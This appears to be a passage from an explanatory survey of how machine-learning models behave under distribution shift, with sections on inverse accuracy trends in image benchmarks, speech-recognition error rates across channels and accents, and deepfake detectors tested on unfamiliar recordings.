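Camelyon17 can even show the opposite trend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. As training went on, accuracy tended to rise slightly at the familiar hospitals and fall at the new one. The trend was much clearer in a second set of models, trained with a penalty that pushed each copy to rely on different features.

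How researchers choose their models can hide such a trend. When Teney and colleagues kept only the plainly trained models with ten passes through the training data and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. Scores were nearly equal at the familiar hospitals but varied widely at the new one, the same pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported in a large 2022 study. Selecting models by their ordinary score has a similar effect, because it discards models that score somewhat lower on the ordinary test but higher elsewhere. Training-domain validation, DomainBed's default way to choose a model, has this problem.

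Few developers would train models like those the penalty produced on Camelyon17, so that experiment is a weaker guide to practice. But Teney and colleagues also used well-known training methods on five other datasets. On four, they found inverse trends to different degrees, meaning that models with higher ordinary scores did worse on the new data. They found the same pattern in published results from three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a language task with many known shortcuts. Tests of question answering, where the new data differed less, showed the usual positive trend.

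Teney and colleagues admit that it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are. Their results also don't rule out a model that does better on both the ordinary test and data from elsewhere, since the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of theirs on both. For the bank, this means including a few assistants with slightly lower studio scores in the telephone test.

### Whether benchmarks that show the line can test for shortcuts

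A benchmark is a standard public test for comparing models. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo argue that benchmarks with accuracy on the line are "misspecified" for testing whether models avoid shortcuts. Their reasoning, as described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), is that a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the new data in such a benchmark. A model that ignores shortcuts has no advantage, so the benchmark can't identify it.

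One medical example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. If a new hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, the shortcut still works and the ordinary test score still predicts the model's performance there. But the model is dangerous for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

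A held-out domain can become less useful as a test of shortcuts if the training domains change. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results with a fourth domain added to Colored MNIST. When colour was related to the label in the usual direction in the added domain, models still failed badly on the domain with reversed colours. When the added domain also mostly reversed the colours, accuracy became much more even across domains, because the training data now included the reversal.

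Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without the line. That makes sense for comparing methods meant to resist shortcuts, but benchmarks chosen this way would give a poor estimate of how often shortcuts cause trouble. If the bank's telephone recordings are typical of its calls and show the line, the studio ranking is useful and the bank has no reason to look for recordings that break it. The noise on CIFAR-10 also shows that the line can be absent without a shortcut.

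### Searching for the examples that an average hides

Models that do better on the ordinary test can do better on another dataset as a whole but worse on some of its examples. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on the picture collection CINIC-10 rose in an almost perfect line with accuracy on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.991). Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, examined how accuracy on single pictures changes as models improve overall. They assembled 1,000 CINIC-10 pictures on which models that scored 20 points higher on CIFAR-10 scored nearly 20 points lower.

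Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a general search method, OODSelect. It works in four steps:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on every out-of-distribution example.
3. Give each example a weight s between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to minimise corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σs)². The first term is the correlation across models after the probit transformation. The second keeps the total weight close to S, the number of examples wanted.
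4. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples with models that took no part in choosing them.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and 20% for the final measurement. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse trend. The table gives the largest subset they list for each dataset. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

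| Held-out data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one hospital's collection | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
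| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, camera site L46 | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where models trained on four collections had to say whether images from another collection showed any abnormality. Salaudeen and colleagues' headline figures for the correlation between the ordinary test score and performance on the new collection are 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Their full results table lists −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the exact value is uncertain, but both figures are negative. On a subset of 30,000 images, the correlation was −0.99.

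The evidence is weaker for PACS and hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, but in these two cases the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a few models with unusual scores may be responsible for the negative figures. PACS also has very little effect to find. They acknowledge that such subsets vary in size and may not exist for every dataset.

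### Whether the selected subsets are an artefact

Someone who searches for a negative correlation will often find one. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 860 of 1,000 pictures. Of the other 140, the better model gets 90 right and the worse model gets 50 right. If those 90 are left out, the worse model scores higher on the remaining 910, which are 91% of the test. Such a subset exists whenever the worse model gets at least one picture right that the better one misses.

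The way a test set's images are selected can also affect the scores of later models. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Because of this selection, models weaker than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A in Taori and colleagues' tests, while stronger ones gained at least 8 points on it for each point they gained on ImageNet.

The best answer to this objection is that OODSelect tested its chosen examples on separate models. If the search had only exploited accidental errors in the models used to choose the examples, the inverse trend should have disappeared in the new models, but it persisted. For chest X-rays, it also held when the two groups of models had entirely different architectures, though at a different strength. But all these models learned from the same training data, so the result shows a stable pattern for models trained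 on that data rather than a fixed property of the images.

Two further controls test other explanations. Random subsets of more than a few dozen examples nearly always kept a clear positive correlation, so taking fewer examples is not enough to reverse the trend. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples usually had correlations near zero or above, so general difficulty does not explain the strongest results. This second control has two weaknesses. The smallest of these subsets have a correlation of exactly 0.00, probably because every model failed on every example, which left no variation to correlate. And among the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44.

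Neither control rules out wrong labels. In a task with two classes, a model that is right on 90% of correctly labelled images would score 10% if all the labels were flipped, and one that is right on 80% would score 20%. Flipped labels therefore produce a perfect inverse trend, in new models as well as old ones. The three largest subsets in the table all come from two-class tasks. Ambiguous pictures can also produce an inverse trend. Kaplun and colleagues show a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a football. Only the better models notice the football, and they name it instead of the dog. Kaplun and colleagues found that label noise and ambiguity explain some of these cases but not all. Having radiologists review a sample of the selected X-rays would help show how much labels matter there.

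A strong negative correlation can also reflect a tiny loss in accuracy. Suppose model B beats model A on the ordinary test. On 77% of the X-rays from a new hospital, A is right 70% of the time and B 69%. On the other 23%, A is right 50% of the time and B 70%. B is slightly worse on most of the images but better overall, by 69.2% to 65.4%, so the hospital should probably choose it. If many models followed this pattern closely, the correlation between ordinary test scores and accuracy on the 77% could be close to −1, even if the best and worst models differed by only a point or two on those images.

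The selected examples also do not yet correspond to a setting in which anyone would use a model. OODSelect produces a list of images but no rule for identifying others like them, and Salaudeen and colleagues tested the lists on new models but not on new patients. There is some evidence that the selected examples have features in common. The share of chest X-rays marked "Pleural Other", a group of conditions of the lung lining, was 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set, and the two sets also differed significantly by sex and race. These differences are too small for a hospital to use them to identify which patients are at risk. In the wildlife photographs, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tended to be in the centre of a daylight picture. Ecologists do work with night-time photographs, so they could collect new infrared pictures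 and check whether the inverse trend returns.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it helps on the new data as a whole. Their example is a social bias present in both the training and test data, which looks harmless in the average but still hurts the people it affects. This argument is convincing for groups that somebody can identify, such as patients with a particular condition, but weaker for images whose only known common feature is that better models tend to miss them.

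The study also provides little evidence about current language models. CivilComments is its only text dataset, and the models used on it, which range from BERT to GPT-2, are small and old by the standards of 2026. The researchers tested vision-language models, which can label pictures without training on the task, and found positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected subsets. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because those models had either trained on neither kind of data or possibly seen all of it.

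In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the usual positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. In the abstract published at NeurIPS, they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. They have released the subsets, so other researchers can check the labels and look for shared conditions without training thousands of models again. If researchers find such a condition, they can collect new examples of it to use as a held-out domain.

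## Speech recognition across channels, accents and speakers

OODSelect can find X-rays on which better models do worse, but nobody has yet found a condition that most of those X-rays share. In speech recognition, many of the conditions that cause errors are already known, such as telephone lines, car noise and Scottish accents, so researchers can test each one directly. The best-known public ranking of speech recognisers averages over some of these conditions and omits others. Two systems with nearly the same average can differ greatly on one accent.

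### How a call differs from a studio recording

A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that range, so the two are easy to confuse. The codec, the software that compresses the call, discards further detail, especially at low bit rates. In a room with hard walls, echoes of one sound run into the next (reverberation). Background noise masks the quieter consonants. A second talker is often worse than other noise, because the recogniser may transcribe the wrong person's words.

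Accent and speaking style change the speech itself. People reading aloud rarely stop halfway through a word or restart a sentence, but callers often do both. An accent mostly introduces sounds that were rare in the training data, but it can also cause concept shift. A New Zealander's "pen", for example, sounds much like an American's "pin".

### What the Open ASR Leaderboard averages over

Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* ranks automatic speech recognition (ASR) models by their average word error rate. The March 2026 version of the paper *ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 86 systems and 12 datasets. The English datasets include audiobooks, TED talks, European Parliament speeches, company earnings calls and recorded meetings.

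Speech recognition test sets differ a lot in difficulty. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) lists results on seven of them for Parakeet 0.6B v2, a recogniser from Nvidia. Its error rate ranges from 1.7% on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, to 11.2% on meetings, with a mean of 6.5%. A company transcribing meetings should therefore expect an error rate about 1.7 times the mean.

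The leaderboard's average leaves out a lot. Ashungafac and colleagues point out that North American and British English dominate the datasets. The earnings calls include many accents, but the dataset groups them by the company's country, which may not be the speaker's. The leaderboard also does not test systems on the same recordings with and without noise or telephone filtering.

In May 2026, the maintainers of the Open ASR Leaderboard added private English recordings, both scripted and conversational, with several accents (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The recordings are private so that developers can't train on them or tune models to them. But the leaderboard's default average still covers only the public sets unless users switch the private ones on.

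Some models appear to have memorised part of the public sets. Hume AI, a voice technology company, tested 11 widely used open models. It reports that several of the highest-scoring ones reproduced the official transcripts of LibriSpeech and the European Parliament set even when the audio contradicted them or the relevant words had been silenced. A low error rate on those sets may therefore be partly due to memorisation.

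### The same recordings over different channels

NatWest is a real bank with the same problem as the imaginary one in the running example. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, its researchers Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people in a quiet place asking banking questions, such as how much they had spent at a certain shop. They then altered the 2,919 usable recordings in five ways and ran 11 configurations of speech recognisers on every version.

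| Condition | What the researchers did to the recordings | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 6.0% |
| Reverberation | Simulated rooms in which a sound takes 0.3 to 0.8 seconds to die away | 9.8% |
| Noise | Added noise, music or babble, from 20 decibels quieter than the speech to 5 decibels louder | 11.8% |
| Telephony | Narrowed the bandwidth and applied telephone codecs | 12.9% |
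| Overlapping talkers | Added competing voices, 5 to 20 decibels quieter than the speaker | 20.0% |
| Combined | Applied device and codec effects together and made the speech quieter | 28.6% |

These shifts are artificial, so the alterations must have caused the whole rise, but the test leaves out the ways real callers change how they speak.

The table doesn't separate unfamiliar audio from audio that is simply harder to understand. Haq and colleagues fine-tuned two of Nvidia's models (trained the finished models further) on British banking questions recorded under telephone-like conditions. The fine-tuned models lost less accuracy on telephony, so part of the original loss was probably due to unfamiliarity, although the same data also taught the models banking vocabulary.

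Some models degraded more than others. Averaged over the six conditions, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of 11.1% when it could process a whole recording at once. One version of Nvidia's Nemotron, a smaller model that transcribes while the caller is still speaking, had an error rate of 20.0%. Haq and colleagues suspect that Nemotron does worse in difficult conditions because it is smaller and was trained on less varied audio.

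Two changes to a recording can together raise a speech recogniser's error rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, reports a test of every combination of three noise levels and four compression levels on the same 100 Turkish sentences. An unmodified version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, had an error rate of 6.6% on the clean recordings. Compression alone raised it by 0.6 points and noise alone by 2.6, but the two together raised it by 6.5. Testing them separately and adding the increases would have predicted a rise of only 3.2 points.

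Word error rate also doesn't directly measure whether the assistant does what the caller asked, which is what the bank cares about. Haq and colleagues passed each transcript to a language model to choose the right database query and fill in details such as the time period. Even on clean recordings, it got 21.9% of the queries wrong. The language model caused some of those errors itself, since it can misinterpret a perfect transcript.

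Across the 11 configurations, a lower word error rate went with more correct queries (a correlation of −0.93), so word error rate is a reasonable basis for choosing a model. But it counts every word equally. The recognisers transcribed the name of one common British retailer correctly in only 56.3% of 2,703 utterances. They also sometimes transcribed "60 days" as "sixteen" or "six", a one-word error that gives the customer a confident answer about the wrong period. One configuration had an error rate of 49.8% with loud competing voices but still led to the right query 67% of the time, because most of its mistakes were extra filler words.

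### Accents and speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) drew wide attention to differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems, which made about twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans. Those systems are now obsolete, but large differences between groups have persisted.

For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) hired 156 people, who between them had 14 English accents, to act out calls between customers and agents. They recorded 128.6 hours of unscripted speech, none of it previously public, so the models they tested can't have trained on it. The mean error rate of 12 open models was lowest for Australian speakers, at 6.2%, and was 7.1% for general American speakers. It was highest for Singaporean speakers, at 14.8%, followed by Chinese (14.6%),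 Scottish (14.1%) and Indian (13.9%) speakers.

Each of the 12 models made 2.2 to 3.5 times as many errors on its worst accent as on its best. The most accurate model, a version of Qwen3-ASR, had error rates ranging from 4.7% to 11.1% across accents. A single model can also distort the average for a group. Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 33.0% for Indian speakers, while its successor, large-v3, had 11.9%. Excluding large-v2 lowers the mean across models for Indian speakers from 13.9% to 12.2%.

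For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the mean was 10.1%, or 1.4 times the general American figure. The 2020 figure was a factor of two, but the speakers, recordings and systems all differ, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured change over time by testing 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on the same eight datasets. None of the systems' developers had used these datasets in their own evaluations. For each dataset, the paper compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

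The gap narrowed with release date by a statistically significant amount on only two of the eight datasets, and on one of those it had widened again in the most recent systems. This is limited evidence of a lack of progress, because with 16 systems a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate trend. Choosing the accent with the most errors also exaggerates the gap somewhat, as with any worst-domain score.

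Metzger and colleagues also found that when a newer system did worse than an older one, the losses were usually larger for the less standard accent. The most extreme was a rise of 65 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS. These are different products with different aims, as Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, but a customer who replaced Whisper with MMS because it was newer would have had that result. The developers would probably not have noticed, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

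African-accented English is even harder for most systems. Ashungafac and colleagues tested 19 of them on recordings from 11 countries. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech and 26.5% on a set of African speakers reading general and medical texts. The average error rate across all systems ranged from 21.3% for Uganda to 31.0% for Nigeria. Whisper's errors also varied with what people said, from 18.1% of words in recordings full of numbers to 73.1% in recordings full of African names.

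LibriSpeech is an unusually easy reference, though. On unscripted conversations between African speakers, Whisper's error rate was 13.5%, lower than its 16.0% on the leaderboard's meetings. The best results in the study came from Sahara V2, which was trained on African English and had an error rate of 11.8% on the read texts. Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara V2, so an outside test would be useful. The model's results by country are also unreliable, because five of the seven figures are identical to its scores on five of the datasets, in the same order.

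The way a system processes audio can also create an accent gap. In the NatWest study, Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of 11.4% on Scottish speakers when it processed whole recordings. When Haq and colleagues fed it audio in one-second pieces to imitate a live call, its error rate rose by 10.8 points, to 22.2%, for Scottish speakers and by 1.1 to 2.6 points for the other three groups. Its average error rate was then 15.2%, almost the same as that of a system from Cohere, which had an error rate of only 14.8% on Scottish speakers.

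### Why error rates from different recordings are hard to compare

Each corpus, or collection of recordings, has its own topics, microphones and speakers, and these can affect the results more than the accent does, so comparing results across these studies doesn't show that one accent is harder to recognize than another. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected accented English from YouTube for *GigaSpeechBench* and tested two of the models that Beck and colleagues had tested on acted calls.

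| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, acted calls | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, YouTube | Whisper large-v3, acted calls | Whisper large-v3, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 10.3% | 7.0% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 17.3% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 24.3% | 17.3% | 27.2% |

On the acted calls, Qwen3-ASR was about equally accurate for all four accents. On YouTube, it made more than three times as many errors for Scottish speakers as for Indian ones. On the NatWest recordings, which it processed whole, it was slightly more accurate for Scottish speakers than for southern English ones. None of these collections alone supports a general conclusion about Scottish accents.

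An apparent difference between countries can likewise come from the type of recording. In the African tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of about 15% in Uganda and 60% in Ghana. The rate was 40% or more only in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, the four countries that supplied recordings of parliamentary debates. Across all those debates, it was 64%. The high error rate in Ghana was therefore probably due to noisy debates with overlapping speakers rather than to Ghanaian accents themselves.

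Having every speaker read the same text removes one of these differences. Several of the datasets Metzger and colleagues used were recorded this way, which makes the accent gaps in them easier to interpret, although microphones and reading skill can still vary between groups.

Transcription conventions also affect error rates. Beck and colleagues' transcribers wrote down every "um" and broken-off word, and used American spelling even for British speakers. A recogniser that leaves out the "ums" and writes "colour" would be marked wrong for both unless the scoring software corrects for these differences, a step called text normalisation. Beck and colleagues used the Open ASR Leaderboard's rules and added some of their own for this dataset, which lowered every model's error rate by about 0.8 to 1.1 points. That is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

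Long recordings raise a further problem, because most recognisers need short pieces and somebody has to decide where to cut. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 10.7% on the acted calls when people marked the cuts by hand, and 42.9% when Beck and colleagues cut the audio every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR's error rate hardly changed (7.9% and 7.8%). The gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on how the audio is cut, and a bank comparing them should cut it the same way it will in its own service.

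All these problems can occur at once. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Dahal and Dahal (2026) collected recordings from 57 Nepali speakers and found error rates of 38% to 55% for models whose makers report 2% to 4% on LibriSpeech. But the speakers recorded themselves remotely with their own equipment, and the text differed from LibriSpeech's. A language model also wrote the reference transcripts for the unscripted part, so a recogniser's correct output could be counted as an error. The gap is so large that accent probably explains some of it, but Dahal and Dahal acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of accent.

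Comparing two models on the same recordings, cut and scored the same way, avoids most of these difficulties. It can also show that a developer's improvements have made a model worse for other users.

### A Turkish model that won its leaderboard

Kadir Göksel Gündüz of Istanbul Technical University fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo, a smaller and faster version of Whisper large-v3, on 997 hours of Turkish speech. He chose the data to resemble the public test sets of a volunteer-run Turkish leaderboard on Hugging Face. More than half of the data came from one podcast collection, and 57 hours came from the training part of one of the test sets.

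The leaderboard's maintainer ran the model himself. It came first on three of the seven rankings, including the overall average and MediaSpeech, a public set of speech from media organisations' YouTube channels. On the maintainer's private set, about 18 hours of what he describes as noisy real-world recordings, the model came fourth, behind three unmodified versions of Whisper, including the one it was built from.

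| Test | Fine-tuned model | Its unmodified base | Whisper large-v3, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech (public) | 9.02% | 12.17% | 11.93% |
| Noisy recordings (private) | 12.82% | 11.87% | 11.35% |
| Outside test, clean sentences | 9.18% | 6.55% | – |
| Outside test, all 20 conditions | 13.49% | 10.92% | – |

Only the maintainer knows exactly what is in the private set, so Gündüz also used the test described above, which a software certification centre had built from 100 Turkish sentences in 20 combinations of noise and compression. The fine-tuned model made more errors than its base in every group of conditions. Across all 20 combinations, the difference was 2.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). Four other fine-tuned models from the same line also did worse than the base.

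Gündüz calls this "acoustic narrowing", meaning that fine-tuning shrinks the range of sound conditions a model handles well. The name may be too specific, because the model also lost 2.6 points on clean sentences, which worse handling of noise would not explain. Gündüz accepts that vocabulary and speaking style may have contributed.

The developers' own checks did not catch the problem. They decided when to stop training the leaderboard model by its score on a development set from FLEURS, the collection of read sentences that also supplied the outside test. The training data included eight hours of FLEURS speech. The model still did worse than its base model on FLEURS sentences.

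The developers then built a selection set to imitate the private noisy recordings, using 120 clips from a pool of broadcasts that also supplied training data. On this set, a successor to the leaderboard model had an error rate of 7.52%, compared with 7.79% for Whisper large-v3 and 8.00% for the original base. The developers submitted the successor, but the maintainer never scored it. In the outside test, it was 1.3 points worse than the base.

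The successor's small lead on only 120 clips may have been luck, though a larger set from the same source would not necessarily have helped. Gündüz later fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on a more varied mixture, averaged several checkpoints from the run, and tested the result on 4,181 clips held out from one of the training sources. It beat the unmodified model by 3.3 points on those clips, but on 715 FLEURS sentences the two scored about the same, at 8.16% and 8.26%. The held-out clips were new to the model but came from a source it had trained on, which is the weakness of training-domain validation described earlier.

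The new model is no worse than its base on FLEURS, so the changes seem to have helped. Gündüz changed the base model, the data and the selection method together and reports only one training run, so it is unclear which change mattered.

The whole case warrants caution because it comes from one author's preprint, and the outside test has only 100 different sentences, not counting the altered versions the testers made. The certification centre designed the test independently, but it belongs to Gündüz's institution and lent him the computers, and his side ran the fine-tuned models on the test. Still, a developer has little reason to invent a result that makes his own winning model look bad, and the result from the maintainer's private set also supports it.

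Gündüz scored 18 systems on MediaSpeech and on the outside test's noisy, compressed sentences. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94, much as such rankings do for many image classifiers. But the leader on MediaSpeech fell to fifth on the outside test, and the unmodified Whisper large-v3 rose to second. A buyer could have used either ranking to avoid bad systems, but the top system depended on the test.

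Gündüz also tested whether fine-tuning always does this kind of damage. He fine-tuned two models on 12.5 hours of one type of Kazakh recording and tested them on the five other types in the same collection. Whisper large-v3's error rate rose by 2.2 points overall. It fell by 10.0 points on parliamentary speeches, which are formal and prepared like the training sentences, but rose by 6.7 on podcasts. Meta's MMS improved on all five types, and its error rate fell by 3.5 points overall. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave nearly the same overall results for both models.

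One possible explanation is that Whisper, which generates its transcript word by word like a language model, can overfit to the phrasing of its new training data. MMS assigns letters to short slices of sound, without a component that works like a language model. But the two models also differ in size, original training data and starting accuracy, so the experiment can't establish the cause. Developers who fine-tune a recogniser can't assume either outcome, and should test both the original and fine-tuned models on recordings from a source they didn't use to train or select the model.

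## Detecting synthetic speech and video from unseen sources

A deepfake detector has to tell genuine recordings from computer-generated ones. Its developers cannot list all the generators it will face, as developers of a speech recogniser can list most of their customers' accents and telephone channels, because new generators keep appearing. If a bank trains a detector on this year's voice-cloning programs, criminals may call next year using a new one. Genuine callers also change their telephones and surroundings, and a detector that mistakes these changes for signs of a fake will lock out real customers.

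### Errors on genuine recordings

In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) tested models on ASVspoof 5, the data from one of a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech. One model had an equal error rate of 0.2% on the validation data and 19.3% on the test data. It recognised every type of fake in the test set almost perfectly, but made errors on the genuine recordings, which had undergone audio compression, some of it extreme. Training on the competition's own data instead lowered the error rate to 7.7%, and adding simulated noise, echoes and distortion lowered it further to 3.6%.

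A detector can fail as badly on genuine speech from a new source as on fakes from a new type of generator. For *AUDETER* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used 21 generators to make fake versions of four collections of genuine speech. They trained one detector on volunteers' recordings and on fakes of them from a single text-to-speech program. Its equal error rate, which would be 50% for guessing, averaged 10.0% across all the text-to-speech programs on other recordings from the volunteers' collection and 48.2% on recordings from the US Congress. The same programs made the fakes in both tests, though the fakes in the second test copied the congressional speeches. On the volunteers' recordings, the error rate was also close to 50% (49.6%) when the fakes came from vocoders, which rebuild a waveform from the acoustic features of a real recording.

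### In-the-Wild in 2022 and today

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Nicolas Müller and colleagues tested whether audio deepfake detectors worked outside the laboratory. They collected genuine and fake speech of 58 public figures from the internet and released it as a test set called In-the-Wild. Many detectors at the time were trained on ASVspoof 2019, which consists of clean, studio-quality speech. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) reports that one of them, AASIST, has an equal error rate of 0.8% on the ASVspoof 2019 test data and 43.0% on In-the-Wild.

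Newer detectors do far better on In-the-Wild. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for comparing detectors, tested a two-billion-parameter speech model from *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model was trained on over 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of speech with various artefacts, in more than 100 languages. Its equal error rate was 1.20% on In-the-Wild but 8.80% on another collection, Fake-or-Real. Chance can't explain the difference, because each test used 1,000 clips and the margin of error is about two points at most. Nor can newer generators, because Fake-or-Real dates from 2019.

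Retraining a detector can improve its result on one outside test and worsen it on another. When Wang and colleagues retrained an existing detector on part of their own data, its error rate fell from 7.5% to 1.9% on In-the-Wild but rose from 7.5% to 22.8% on DFADD, a set of fakes from recent text-to-speech programs. They suspected that two generators with very recognisable traces had dominated the training. A similar detector that learned from the other generators first, and from those two only later, had error rates of 2.3% on In-the-Wild and 6.3% on DFADD. The 1.9% may be slightly too low, because Wang and colleagues report the best In-the-Wild result among their retrained models.

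Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues list one detector's error rate on In-the-Wild as 7.5% before retraining, but the same detector has an error rate of 12.8% in DetectZoo's test.

### Deepfakes that people had doubts about

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test from material that people had actually come across. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, and later the general public, could submit suspicious recordings and pictures. The researchers added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Seven people labelled the items by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they could not decide on.

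Chandra and colleagues tested three openly available detectors for each type of material, first unmodified and then after fine-tuning on 60% of the collection. The table gives the average AUC of the three detectors for each type.

| Material | Detectors' original test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024, unmodified | Deepfake-Eval-2024, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
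| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The paper's headline figures are average drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are percentages of the original AUC, not percentage points. The individual results for video show an average drop of about 41%, however. A detector that loses half of a near-perfect AUC is little better than chance at telling real from fake.

Part of the drop reflects harder material, since people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. As a rough estimate, most of the loss for audio came from unfamiliarity, because fine-tuning recovered about 39 of the 48 lost points. That recovery may be overstated, as the collection includes near-copies, such as different croppings of one video, which could appear in both the fine-tuning and test data. When a clip's source did not show whether it was fake, the analysts called it fake only if it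 sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the audio labels also favour detectors.

Unmodified video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. Fine-tuning on other diffusion videos reduced the difference to 5%. Background music, which any forger can add, was harder to deal with. Even the fine-tuned audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with music, mostly because they missed more fakes.

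### What better tuning showed

For images, fine-tuning recovered only about 8 of the 43 lost points. The best of the three fine-tuned detectors was right 69% of the time, compared with 82% for the best commercial one. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) showed that the small gain was due largely to weak training rather than to the intrinsic difficulty of the images. The simplest of the three detectors, a single layer on top of a pretrained vision network, had scored 63%, compared with 61% for calling every image fake. By training the whole network instead of only the top layer, and choosing the learning rate and its schedule carefully, they raised its accuracy to 81%.

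Their best model had an AUC of 0.89, so unfamiliarity probably accounts for about 35 of the 43 lost points, not 8. A reference model measures a domain's difficulty only if it is well trained.

However, Castaneda and colleagues trained and tuned their models on 1,161 images from Deepfake-Eval-2024 and tested them on the other 789. The 81% is therefore an in-distribution score. The commercial companies had not seen the test data, so their detectors faced a harder task. The best commercial detector also seems to have a threshold that avoids false alarms. Of the images it flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Its accuracy might be higher at another threshold.

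The 81% result suggests that a newsroom that labels about a thousand images from its own inbox could match a leading commercial product on similar images, but it doesn't show how well this would work on images from next year's generators. Castaneda and colleagues could have tested performance on later images by training on those from the first months of 2024 and testing on those from the last months.

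### Leaving out one generator at a time

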